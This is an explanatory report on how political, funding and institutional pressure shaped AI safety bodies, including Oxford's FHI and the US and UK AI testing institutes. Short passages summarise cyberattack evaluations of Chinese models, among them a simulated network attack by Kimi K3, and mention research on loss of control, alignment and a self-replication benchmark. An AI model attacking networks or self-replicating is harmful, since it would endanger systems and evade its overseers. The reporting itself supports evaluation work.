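# How political and cultural pressure shapes what AI safety organisations study and say

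## Who AI safety organisations depend on, and how to recognise pressure

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. These harms range from chatbots helping someone make a biological weapon to AI systems escaping human control entirely. An AI safety organisation is a public body, nonprofit, academic group or company team whose stated purpose includes preventing such harm. Very few of these organisations earn enough to support themselves, so they depend on money from governments, donors, universities and technology companies. Many also need access to those companies' models, and all need someone to take their findings seriously. Anyone who can withdraw one of these things has some influence over what the organisations study and say in public.

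### Where the field came from

AI safety began well outside mainstream computer science. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a safe and very powerful AI. The institute later shifted its focus to the dangers of such a system and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Burden, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Both men belonged to an online group of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds.

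Two more movements grew up around FHI. In 2006 its staff helped start the blog that led to LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalists, who try to find and correct errors in their own reasoning. Toby Ord, an early hire, helped found effective altruism (EA), which uses evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good. The investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were key early funders, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) tells FHI's history at length.

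Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) drew recruits and money to AI safety. Two years later, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave machine-learning engineers five problems they could work on. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the 2016 paper with turning the philosophers' worry into a technical programme.

AI safety grew fastest after 2022. That year the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into the field through a grantmaker called the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how talk of existential risk from AI soon reached newspapers and policymakers. ChatGPT had come out by then, and governments wanted advice. In early 2023 Britain put its first £100 million into what became its testing institute,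 and the United States launched its own that November, according to Kraus (2025) in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. The number of people working full-time on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025.

### Who can cut off what

One public testing body is the US centre, a small Commerce Department office that assesses new AI models. It started as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congress controls that money, while the administration controls the staff, and a director who arrived in April 2026 lost the job within days. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) predicts more partisan influence over federal agencies because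 recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced their independence. The centre also depends on AI companies, which agreed under President Biden to share details of their models but could stop because the agreement was voluntary.

Nonprofits such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research group that spun out of FHI, depend mostly on donors. Leicht writes in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that the policy field grew up on very few funders, above all the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and that many organisations have no other source of money. Nonprofits that test AI models also need the cooperation of the companies that make them, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that these companies choose their own outside testers. A tester with embarrassing findings therefore has reason to worry about getting the next contract.

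Standing is harder to measure than money, but politicians can damage it quickly. Senator Ted Cruz portrayed GovAI's staff as foreign agents, and Leicht argues that such damage spreads because outsiders see safety groups as a single bloc, so one group's scandal or failed campaign hurts the others. Academics affect standing more slowly, by deciding what belongs to the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that a discipline's boundaries affect which researchers count as experts and who is heard in public debate.

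An academic group depends on its university as well as its donors, because the university decides whether the group can spend what donors offer. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford had generous donors, but the university froze its hiring and fundraising in late 2020. During the pandemic, a philanthropist offered to pay for a larger version of an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19. The university would have found the grant too difficult to handle, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened. FHI then asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, but staff said this was badly received. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 headcount, and Oxford closed it in April 2024.

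Company teams, such as the alignment researchers at Google DeepMind who try to make AI systems do what people intend, depend more on a single organisation than any other AI safety group does. Their employer pays them, sets the team's size, provides models and computing power, and approves what they publish. The employer must also consider investors, customers and governments, and a penalty aimed at the company can affect the safety team even if nobody has mentioned the team. The researchers' main leverage is that they can leave and that other companies want to hire them.

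### The four ways pressure works

Pressure means an expected reward or penalty that changes what an organisation does or says without changing what its members believe. It can be legitimate, since voters elect governments partly to redirect public bodies, and donors have no obligation to fund anyone.

| Way | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct order | Someone with authority tells the organisation to do something or to stop | Oxford froze FHI's hiring in 2020 (Ough) |
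| Condition on money or access | The supplier attaches terms | A reinsurance company part-funded FHI in its early days, and FHI had to do research on insurance (Ough) |
| Anticipation of a penalty | People hold back before anyone has threatened them | Two former US officials withheld their names from reporters to spare the testing centre's current staff from repercussions (ABC News) |
| Selection | Funders and employers choose people who already fit | The same few funders, with the same idea of a good organisation, decided which safety groups got started (Leicht) |

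People who anticipate pressure censor themselves. When they hold back because they saw somebody else punished, this is usually called a chilling effect. It takes almost no effort from the powerful party, since a minister who dismisses one director may never need to raise the subject with the next.

Selection differs from the other kinds of pressure because it need not change anyone's behaviour. Suppose a funder backs ten groups that prefer technical research and turns down ten that prefer social research. The staff of the surviving groups can all truthfully say that nobody has ever told them what to think. The reward and the penalty still shape the field by deciding who is in it.

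That also makes selection hard to prove. Philanthropy on extreme AI risk is "unusually focused on technical, rather than social issues", according to *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that several scholars complained that the field's ties to EA and rationalism made it ideologically uniform. Selection would explain both observations, but a funder who had considered the alternatives with an open mind and concluded that technical work does more good would make the same pattern of grants.

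### A research project disappears after an election

In a hypothetical case, a government institute has six people studying how AI-written propaganda affects voters. An election brings in a party that regards such research as censorship. Four months later, the institute closes the project and moves all six people to research on cyberattacks. Pressure from the new government is the obvious explanation and may well be the right one, but at least three others fit the same facts.

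If an organisation dropped a project under pressure, its staff still think the project is worth doing. They stopped because a minister told them to, or because the director expected a smaller budget otherwise. An order or a letter about the budget would be close to conclusive evidence. Without one, it helps to look at what staff do once the penalty no longer applies to them. If they resign and take up the same project at a university a month later, they had probably not changed their minds about it. Finished results that remain unpublished are another sign of pressure, since an organisation that had only moved people to more urgent work would have no reason to hide what they had already found.

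Persuasion would mean that the staff really changed their minds. Perhaps the new minister pointed out that three universities were running the same study with better data, and the staff checked and agreed. In that case they should be able to state the argument, outsiders should find that it holds up, and people who have since left the institute should still accept it. But this minister also sets the budget, and people are good at finding merit in arguments made by those who fund them. The question is whether the same argument would have persuaded the staff if it had come from a stranger with no power over them.

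An institute might also cut back its work on AI-written propaganda after an election because the evidence changed. For example, a large trial might have found that such propaganda barely shifts votes. If so, the trial should predate the decision, and institutes in countries that had no election should be cutting back too.

The most mundane explanation is that the institute had to prioritise. The staff still value the propaganda research and nobody has pressured them to drop it, but there are only six of them, and a new AI model has just proved able to break into hospital networks. If so, planning documents from before the election might already have ranked cyberattacks higher, and the institute would probably also have cut a project or two that the new government liked.

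The most useful comparison would be with what the institute would have done if the other party had won. Nobody can observe that, but similar institutes abroad give a rough idea. More than one explanation can also be true, since a director who had been tired of the project for a year may find the election a convenient time to end it.

Kraus applies this kind of check to a real change, in governments rather than safety organisations. In 2025 the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety", after two years of talking a good deal about risks. Kraus gives a lot of weight to Donald Trump's return to the White House, but that does not explain France's earlier change of position. In late 2023, a year before Trump's election, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing European rules for general-purpose AI that France had proposed 18 months earlier. In between, ChatGPT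 had come out and the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of Mistral's co-founders, a former French digital minister, was campaigning for lighter rules. Industry lobbying explains the French reversal better than events in Washington do. Kraus also mentions the growing evidence that AI is profitable and useful, and a government that took AI's benefits more seriously for that reason was responding to evidence rather than to pressure.

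### How much each kind of evidence proves

The cases in the following sections rest on very uneven evidence. From strongest to weakest, it comes in five kinds:

1. A written order. Anyone can read it, and it fixes who wanted what. The nearest example so far is the White House's AI Action Plan of 2025, which recommended taking misinformation, diversity and climate change out of the Commerce Department's guidelines on AI risk, as Kraus reports.
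2. A reason stated by the decision-maker. When the US testing centre got its second name, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", a remark that appears in ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development*. People in power do choose reasons that sound good, and some give none: Oxford's statement on FHI mentioned only that it regularly considers "the best structures" for its research.
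3. Named testimony. A witness who gives a name has something to lose, and others can reply. It counts for more when it cuts against the witness's own side, as when Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once a senior member of FHI's staff, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".
4. Anonymous testimony. The report that the US testing centre's officials now answer informally to the White House rests on the two unnamed former officials who spoke to the press. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) stands on thinner ground, because Reuters was relaying another outlet's story, and that outlet had the plan from an unnamed White House official.
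5. Timing alone. One thing happened, and then another did.

FHI's closure shows that timing can be a very misleading guide to cause, because the institute's decline began before the scandal that seems to explain it. In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, along with an apology, after learning that a critic was about to release it. Oxford suspended and investigated him, and it closed the institute 15 months after the email came out. But the freeze on hiring and fundraising was already more than two years old when the email appeared, and in 2019 FHI's own staff had listed administrative trouble among the most likely reasons the institute might end. The investigation ended with the university telling Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says he later asked whether the email had played any part in the closure and that Oxford said no. Ough notes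 that the university has not contradicted this. The scandal may still have cost FHI allies it needed.

Nobody disputes that the freeze happened, but the motive for it is unclear. FHI's staff saw hostility from the philosophy faculty. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, described something closer to a lack of understanding, because the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world.

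The ranking is biased because direct orders and conditions on money tend to leave documents behind, which puts them near the top. Anticipation and selection mostly leave no record, since they result in things like a paper nobody wrote or a group that never got its first grant. One would therefore expect to find weak evidence of self-censorship whether it is rare or common. The best evidence of selection would probably be a funder's list of the applications it rejected, with reasons, but funders seldom publish one.

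## How the US government changed its AI testing centre

President Biden's administration set up the US testing centre in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Anthropic and OpenAI soon agreed to let the centre study their models, in deals that NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the first of their kind. The centre and its British counterpart also tested a model together before its release, and NIST assembled a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups to help with the science. The centre had no power to give orders, but it mattered because it had good technical staff and outsiders could read its findings.

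President Trump's administration has since changed the centre's staffing plans, the wording of its research agreements, its name (twice), its leadership, its freedom to publish and who it reports to. The centre still tests models. Official texts show the changes of wording and name, but the evidence for the publication halt and the new reporting line comes mainly from anonymous officials.

### Planned job cuts and a new research agreement

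The administration's first step came in February 2025, when it began dismissing probationary employees, who are new to their jobs and easier to fire, across the federal government. Axios reported that the centre was among the targets. Most of the centre's staff were on probation because it was so new, and Axios left open whether officials wanted them gone because of what they worked on or because they were easy to fire.

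The wider layoff plan supports the second explanation. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST was preparing to lay off 497 people, including more than half of the staff who ran subsidies for semiconductor factories. The subsidy staff had nothing to do with AI safety. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier (Fortune, 2025).

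On the other hand, Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and nobody had invited the centre's staff. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced the same month that she was leaving, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. The administration clearly had little sympathy for the centre's mission, but that does not show that the mission was the reason for the planned cuts.

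The March 2025 change of wording is much easier to trace to politics. NIST sent the consortium's members a new version of their cooperative research agreement, the contract under which outside scientists work with the centre. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED report, compares the two versions. NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and on tools for tracing where content came from. Biometric Update adds that the old version strongly encouraged members to look for models that discriminated by gender, race, age or economic position.

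Trump complained of "ideological bias" in AI in an executive order in January 2025. By April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) described the directive as reaching government scientists and their partners. In practice, the administration was concerned with bias in one political direction, although the phrase sounds neutral and it is reasonable to measure whether a chatbot leans towards one party. In July 2025, Trump barred federal agencies from buying chatbots that displayed partisan bias, and the order gave diversity programmes, critical race theory and "transgenderism" as examples, according to Michigan Public (2025). NIST's agreement therefore replaced one politically coded idea of bias with another.

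The agreement applied to outside partners, not the centre's own employees, and it set research priorities without prescribing results. Neither WIRED nor Biometric Update names a project that a member abandoned because of it. The narrowing may also have begun earlier. A consortium member writes in Tech Policy Press that they asked for every working group to cover bias and discrimination, but the group on society and technology instead became one on safety and security. The same writer says that over a decade the favoured word changed from "ethical" to "trustworthy", "responsible", "safe" and finally "secure". On this view, the administration sped up a change that people in AI safety had helped to start.

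### Two new names

In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in doing so made the complaint about censorship quoted in the previous section. He also promised that the centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping commercial AI secure by national security standards (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Britain had removed "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier.

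Some of the centre's supporters in Congress also wanted to rename it, so hostility to the centre does not fully explain the new name. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said in February 2025 that he would reintroduce a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and Axios noted that earlier legislation to rename it had backers in both parties. Obernolte later campaigned to make the centre a permanent part of NIST. Legislators like him may have wanted to drop the word "safety" to keep the centre open under a president who disliked the word.

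In May 2026, NIST also removed "safety" from the consortium's name. It said the change reflected "newly expanded goals", namely AI innovation and adoption, and would help carry out Trump's AI Action Plan. The National (2026) reports that the consortium's six task groups would still focus on measuring and evaluating AI.

By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change had little to do with the centre itself, because Trump had ordered the whole executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). NIST followed the order even in its most technical publications. A bulletin from NIST (2026) on 9 November used the new abbreviation but otherwise showed no sign of which administration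 was in office. It announced a draft report on attacks against "SI systems", covering the types of attack, the attackers' goals and the possible defences.

### Two directors leave within three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Burns was out within days, and there are two accounts of why.

Ian Duncan of the Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House pushed Burns out after four days in the job. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's report, officials asked Burns to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in open conflict with the administration over military use of its models.

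The Commerce Department gave a milder account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. It said Burns was still completing the paperwork to join when the department chose Chris Fall instead. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

The accounts conflict on whether Burns had started and on who made the decision. They conflict less on the motive, because the department gave none. It praised Fall's scientific leadership but did not explain what had changed since it picked Burns, and in the statement Mitchell quotes, it did not deny that Anthropic was the reason. The Post's version is more convincing because it explains why the department would reverse its own choice so fast, though it depends on anonymous testimony.

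If the Post is right, the White House applied pressure through its choice of who could run the centre. This could affect far more than one job, because many of the people qualified to run such a centre have worked for Anthropic or might want to. However, the White House did not remove everyone with a background in AI safety. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

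Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told reporters that his appointment had always been meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*. The department's announcement in April had called him simply "the next Director". Representative Ro Khanna later cited press reports that the White House had ousted Fall too, but the department confirmed only a resignation, and there is little evidence that he was forced out. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office three weeks earlier, became the centre's acting head. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the centre still had no permanent leader.

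### Who stopped the centre from publishing

In early May 2026 the centre seemed to be growing in importance. The Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the centre test their models. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. Later that month the department removed its web page about the agreements without giving a reason.

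On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, directing the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order.

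Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's findings. One of the officials behind the instruction was Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre would keep testing models and working with other agencies.

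The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the administration has not published a written instruction. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, did not dispute the story, but replied that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. The White House therefore probably halted publication, and Cairncross probably took part, but the motive is less certain.

Dislike of the centre's findings may explain the halt, though no report mentions a finding that anyone wanted to suppress. A struggle over who controls the work fits the facts at least as well. Some officials complained to the Journal that the June order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, though Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a clash between the two nine days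 later. Pressure from industry is a weaker explanation, because OpenAI had called for a stronger centre only the week before the halt.

Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House also refused in August to publish the framework for evaluating AI models that it had just gone over with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. In *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center questioned whether an administration that had gutted its own agencies could be trusted to oversee AI risks.

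### What Congress asked

The first complaint came from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. In a letter of 26 June 2026, he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let the centre keep working and publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported the NSA's new role and thought the two bodies could work together. He argued mainly that the centre's public reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

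In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). Ten days later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sent Lutnick a letter about the centre. He asked for the specific justification for removing Burns and Fall, deleting the page on testing agreements, and blocking the centre's assessment reports. He also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and asked for answers by 1 September.

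Budd's letter is probably the better evidence that something had gone wrong, because as a Republican he took a political risk by sending it. A Democrat has an obvious interest in accusing the Trump administration of suppressing research.

### Officials answer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters reported the plan, citing The Information, which did not name the officials. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

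According to the same report, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. That would have been around April, the month in which Burns arrived and left. If the claim is true, the White House shared control of the centre before anyone halted its publications, which makes it harder to describe the change as a White House takeover. But a Commerce official has some reason to present a loss of control as the secretary's own idea.

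The Associated Press published a fuller account on 8 November, which ABC News carried. Two former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Transformer puts the centre's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, which includes its regular $10 million a year and half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

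### What the centre published before and after the halt

NIST's public list of the centre's output shows several new items since June 2026. The Associated Press also wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which overstates the change.

| Period | Assessments of particular models | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Under Biden, to January 2025 | A joint test with the UK institute before a model's release | Draft guidelines for developers |
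| As CAISI, June 2025 to the halt in June 2026 | DeepSeek's models (September 2025), Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025), DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Papers on the statistics of testing and on monitoring models after release; an agreement to help agencies evaluate the AI they buy |
| After the halt | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (July 2026), GLM-5.3 (after mid-August) | Guidance on handling incidents during training and testing; a draft on measuring uplift |

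All six models or families in the last two rows are Chinese. The centre published about as many assessments in the months after the halt as in the year before it, and the first one after the halt, on GLM-5.2, appeared less than six weeks after the Journal's story. Either the halt never covered Chinese models or officials soon made an exception for them. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), the centre had published more than 40 evaluations before the halt. NIST lists far fewer, and the figure may include tests that the centre ran but never published.

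The centre had therefore mostly stopped publishing separate reports on American models before anyone told it to stop publishing. Its recent reports include American models mainly as a standard for judging Chinese ones. Still, the halt prevented the centre from resuming separate reports on American models just after Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing.

One consequence within weeks was that the public learned the centre's verdict on a company's safeguards from the company itself. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models because it was worried about their hacking abilities, then lifted the restrictions about two weeks later. Anthropic announced that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", a statement that Mitchell quotes. The claim may well be accurate, but the public had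 no report to check it against.

A measure of Chinese censorship also disappeared from the centre's evaluations. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and to publish the results where appropriate. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* included a score for this in November 2025. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 did not include one, and Khanna complained that August that the centre was no longer publishing such results.

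He linked this to the turmoil at the centre, but the measure had disappeared before the halt and Fall's departure. Partisan pressure is a poor explanation, because the administration had asked for exactly this research and would have welcomed the results. The centre's small staff may have chosen to spend its time on hacking and biology instead.

### Did the findings change too?

The centre's published reports are more mixed than one would expect if officials were distorting its results to make American models look better and Chinese ones look worse.

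NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the Chinese model about eight months behind the leading American ones, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. The centre, a US government office, backed its less flattering estimate with reasons that others can check. It fixed its set of tests before seeing the results, included tests that no developer could have trained on, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to confirm that it was running the model properly. It also reported that the Chinese model was cheaper to use than its closest American rival on five of seven tests.

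The July assessments, which came after the halt, also contain some good news for Chinese developers. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model as probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. Its hacking ability matched that of an American model only four months older. GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

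The strongest check on the centre is similar work done abroad. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the UK institute separately tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models had shrunk in 2026. The American results suggest the same trend.

The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They told it to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also warns that the simulated network had no defenders and that most of the results come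 from a small set of tests. A US official who wanted to distort these results would have needed British scientists to cooperate.

No one has publicly described an order to change a result, even anonymously. The documented changes are to the words NIST uses, the topics it asks partners to study and the results the public gets to see. Publishing only some results can mislead people even when every published number is right. A reader who sees detailed reports on the weaknesses of six Chinese releases, and no comparable reports on American ones, may conclude that the American models have fewer weaknesses than they actually have.

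The evidence is poorest for reports that stayed inside the government, because outsiders can't compare them with British work as they can the published ones. If officials had softened a finding about an American model, the change would most likely be in an unpublished report.

The centre's methods remain open to inspection. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI model. NIST published it on 24 November and invited comments until February 2027. Testers use uplift studies to find out, for example, whether a chatbot would help a novice make a biological weapon. This is a central question in AI safety, even if NIST no longer uses that term.

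### The case for closer ties to the White House

Supporters of the new reporting line argue that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Another argument is that test results should be kept secret because publishing them might help attackers.

The argument about prominence is based on a real problem. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work, reports that the centre was only marginally involved when the government restricted Anthropic's models. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do, and his office seems to have run its own tests days before they went offline, but the decision came out of a contest among people who had influence with the president. Good evidence had little effect because the people who had it had too little access to the people deciding. Moving senior staff to the White House might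 fix that, but it would also take three leaders away from a small office that already lacks a director. A president's aides may also listen most readily to staff who tell them what they hope to hear.

The case on funding is weaker. Congress sets the centre's regular budget, and the loan from the technology fund is the only sign that the executive branch can find much more. The most concrete offer of money in 2026 was a House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would raise the centre's budget to $20 million and write its duties into law. Transformer argues that such a law would help protect the centre from political influence. A draft of another bill would authorise $100 million.

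The government has good reason to withhold some findings, such as an unpatched flaw or a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, but not all of them. The centre's Kimi K3 assessment, published after the halt, shows that it can release overall scores for hacking ability without explaining how to carry out an attack. Kimi K3 may be a special case, because it was about to be free for anyone to download and defenders needed a warning, whereas the government can still keep an unreleased American model out of attackers' hands. That difference could justify delaying publication until the model's release, or publishing a summary with a classified annex. It would not explain why the Commerce Department deleted a page that only announced which companies had agreed to testing.

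Britain offers some evidence that a testing institute can be close to government and still make its findings public. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. But the institute publishes its comparisons of leading models. Documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic list vulnerabilities that it found in their systems, and list none found by the American centre.

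## Whether the UK institute's work changed with its name

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also announced a criminal misuse team within the institute, which would work with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

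The Paris AI Action Summit had ended days before. Britain had started the series in 2023 with a summit on AI safety, a subject that Vance played down in Paris. Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing declaration. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that the British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

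The government said that the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Kyle said that its work "won't change". Both statements could be true only if the institute had not been working on bias before, which is what his department claimed. UKTN's article *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "Bias and freedom of speech have never been priorities for the Institute".

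### Whether bias had ever been a priority

The founding documents contradict the spokesperson on bias. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four evaluation priorities: misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. It listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" under effects on society. The UK government's launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised research on all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Freedom of speech was not among the four priorities, so the documents support that part of the spokesperson's claim.

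The institute also did some of this research. Its staff invented profiles of teenagers and asked a chatbot to recommend careers for them (AI Safety Institute, 2024). For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the chatbot suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The staff also repeated an earlier study of AI-generated images and found that newer models still produced stereotypes.

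These were demonstrations for the 2023 summit, and the institute's focus was already changing when it published them. It planned to build on the bias work by measuring "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning how chatbots affect people's feelings and beliefs. Its first technical results, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry, biology, autonomous agents and safeguards. Bias had therefore been a stated priority in 2023 and had become a much lower one a year before Kyle's speech. The department's "never" was false, though it could have defended "not recently".

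Kyle was more careful in a written statement to Parliament ten days later, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He maintained that the name matched the priorities the team had "always focussed on", but said only that its work did not "centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. On the same day, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that the department would deal with bias outside the institute. He pointed to its work on AI assurance and to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI.

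### What ended, what continued and what grew

The institute's published work changed much less than the announcement implied. The comparison below mainly uses the AI Security Institute's list of its own posts, with figures from *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung) and *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025).

| | Before the renaming | After it, to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Demonstrations, published in February 2024 | No post on the subject |
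| Effects on people and society | Tests of "impacts on society"; one post on human influence | Four posts on human influence; a new team on societal resilience |
| Loss of control | Tests of autonomous agents; early work on arguing that a system is safe | Research on alignment and control; a self-replication benchmark; a large grant programme |
| Hacking | Part of the standard tests | At least seven posts in 2026 on models' hacking ability |
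| Other crime | No dedicated team | A team working with the Home Office; a method for testing help with fraud |
| Models tested, in total | 16 by November 2024 | More than 30 by December 2025 |
| Technical staff | More than 30 researchers in May 2024 | More than 100 in 2026 |

Research on bias is the only line of work that clearly ended. In May 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed six areas of risk: hacking, dangerous science, crime, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Career advice was still on the agenda, but the institute now asked whether it helped or harmed people's wellbeing, not whether rich and poor teenagers got different advice, as it had in 2023. The institute does not publish all its research objectives, so some work on bias may continue unpublished, but nothing public suggests it.

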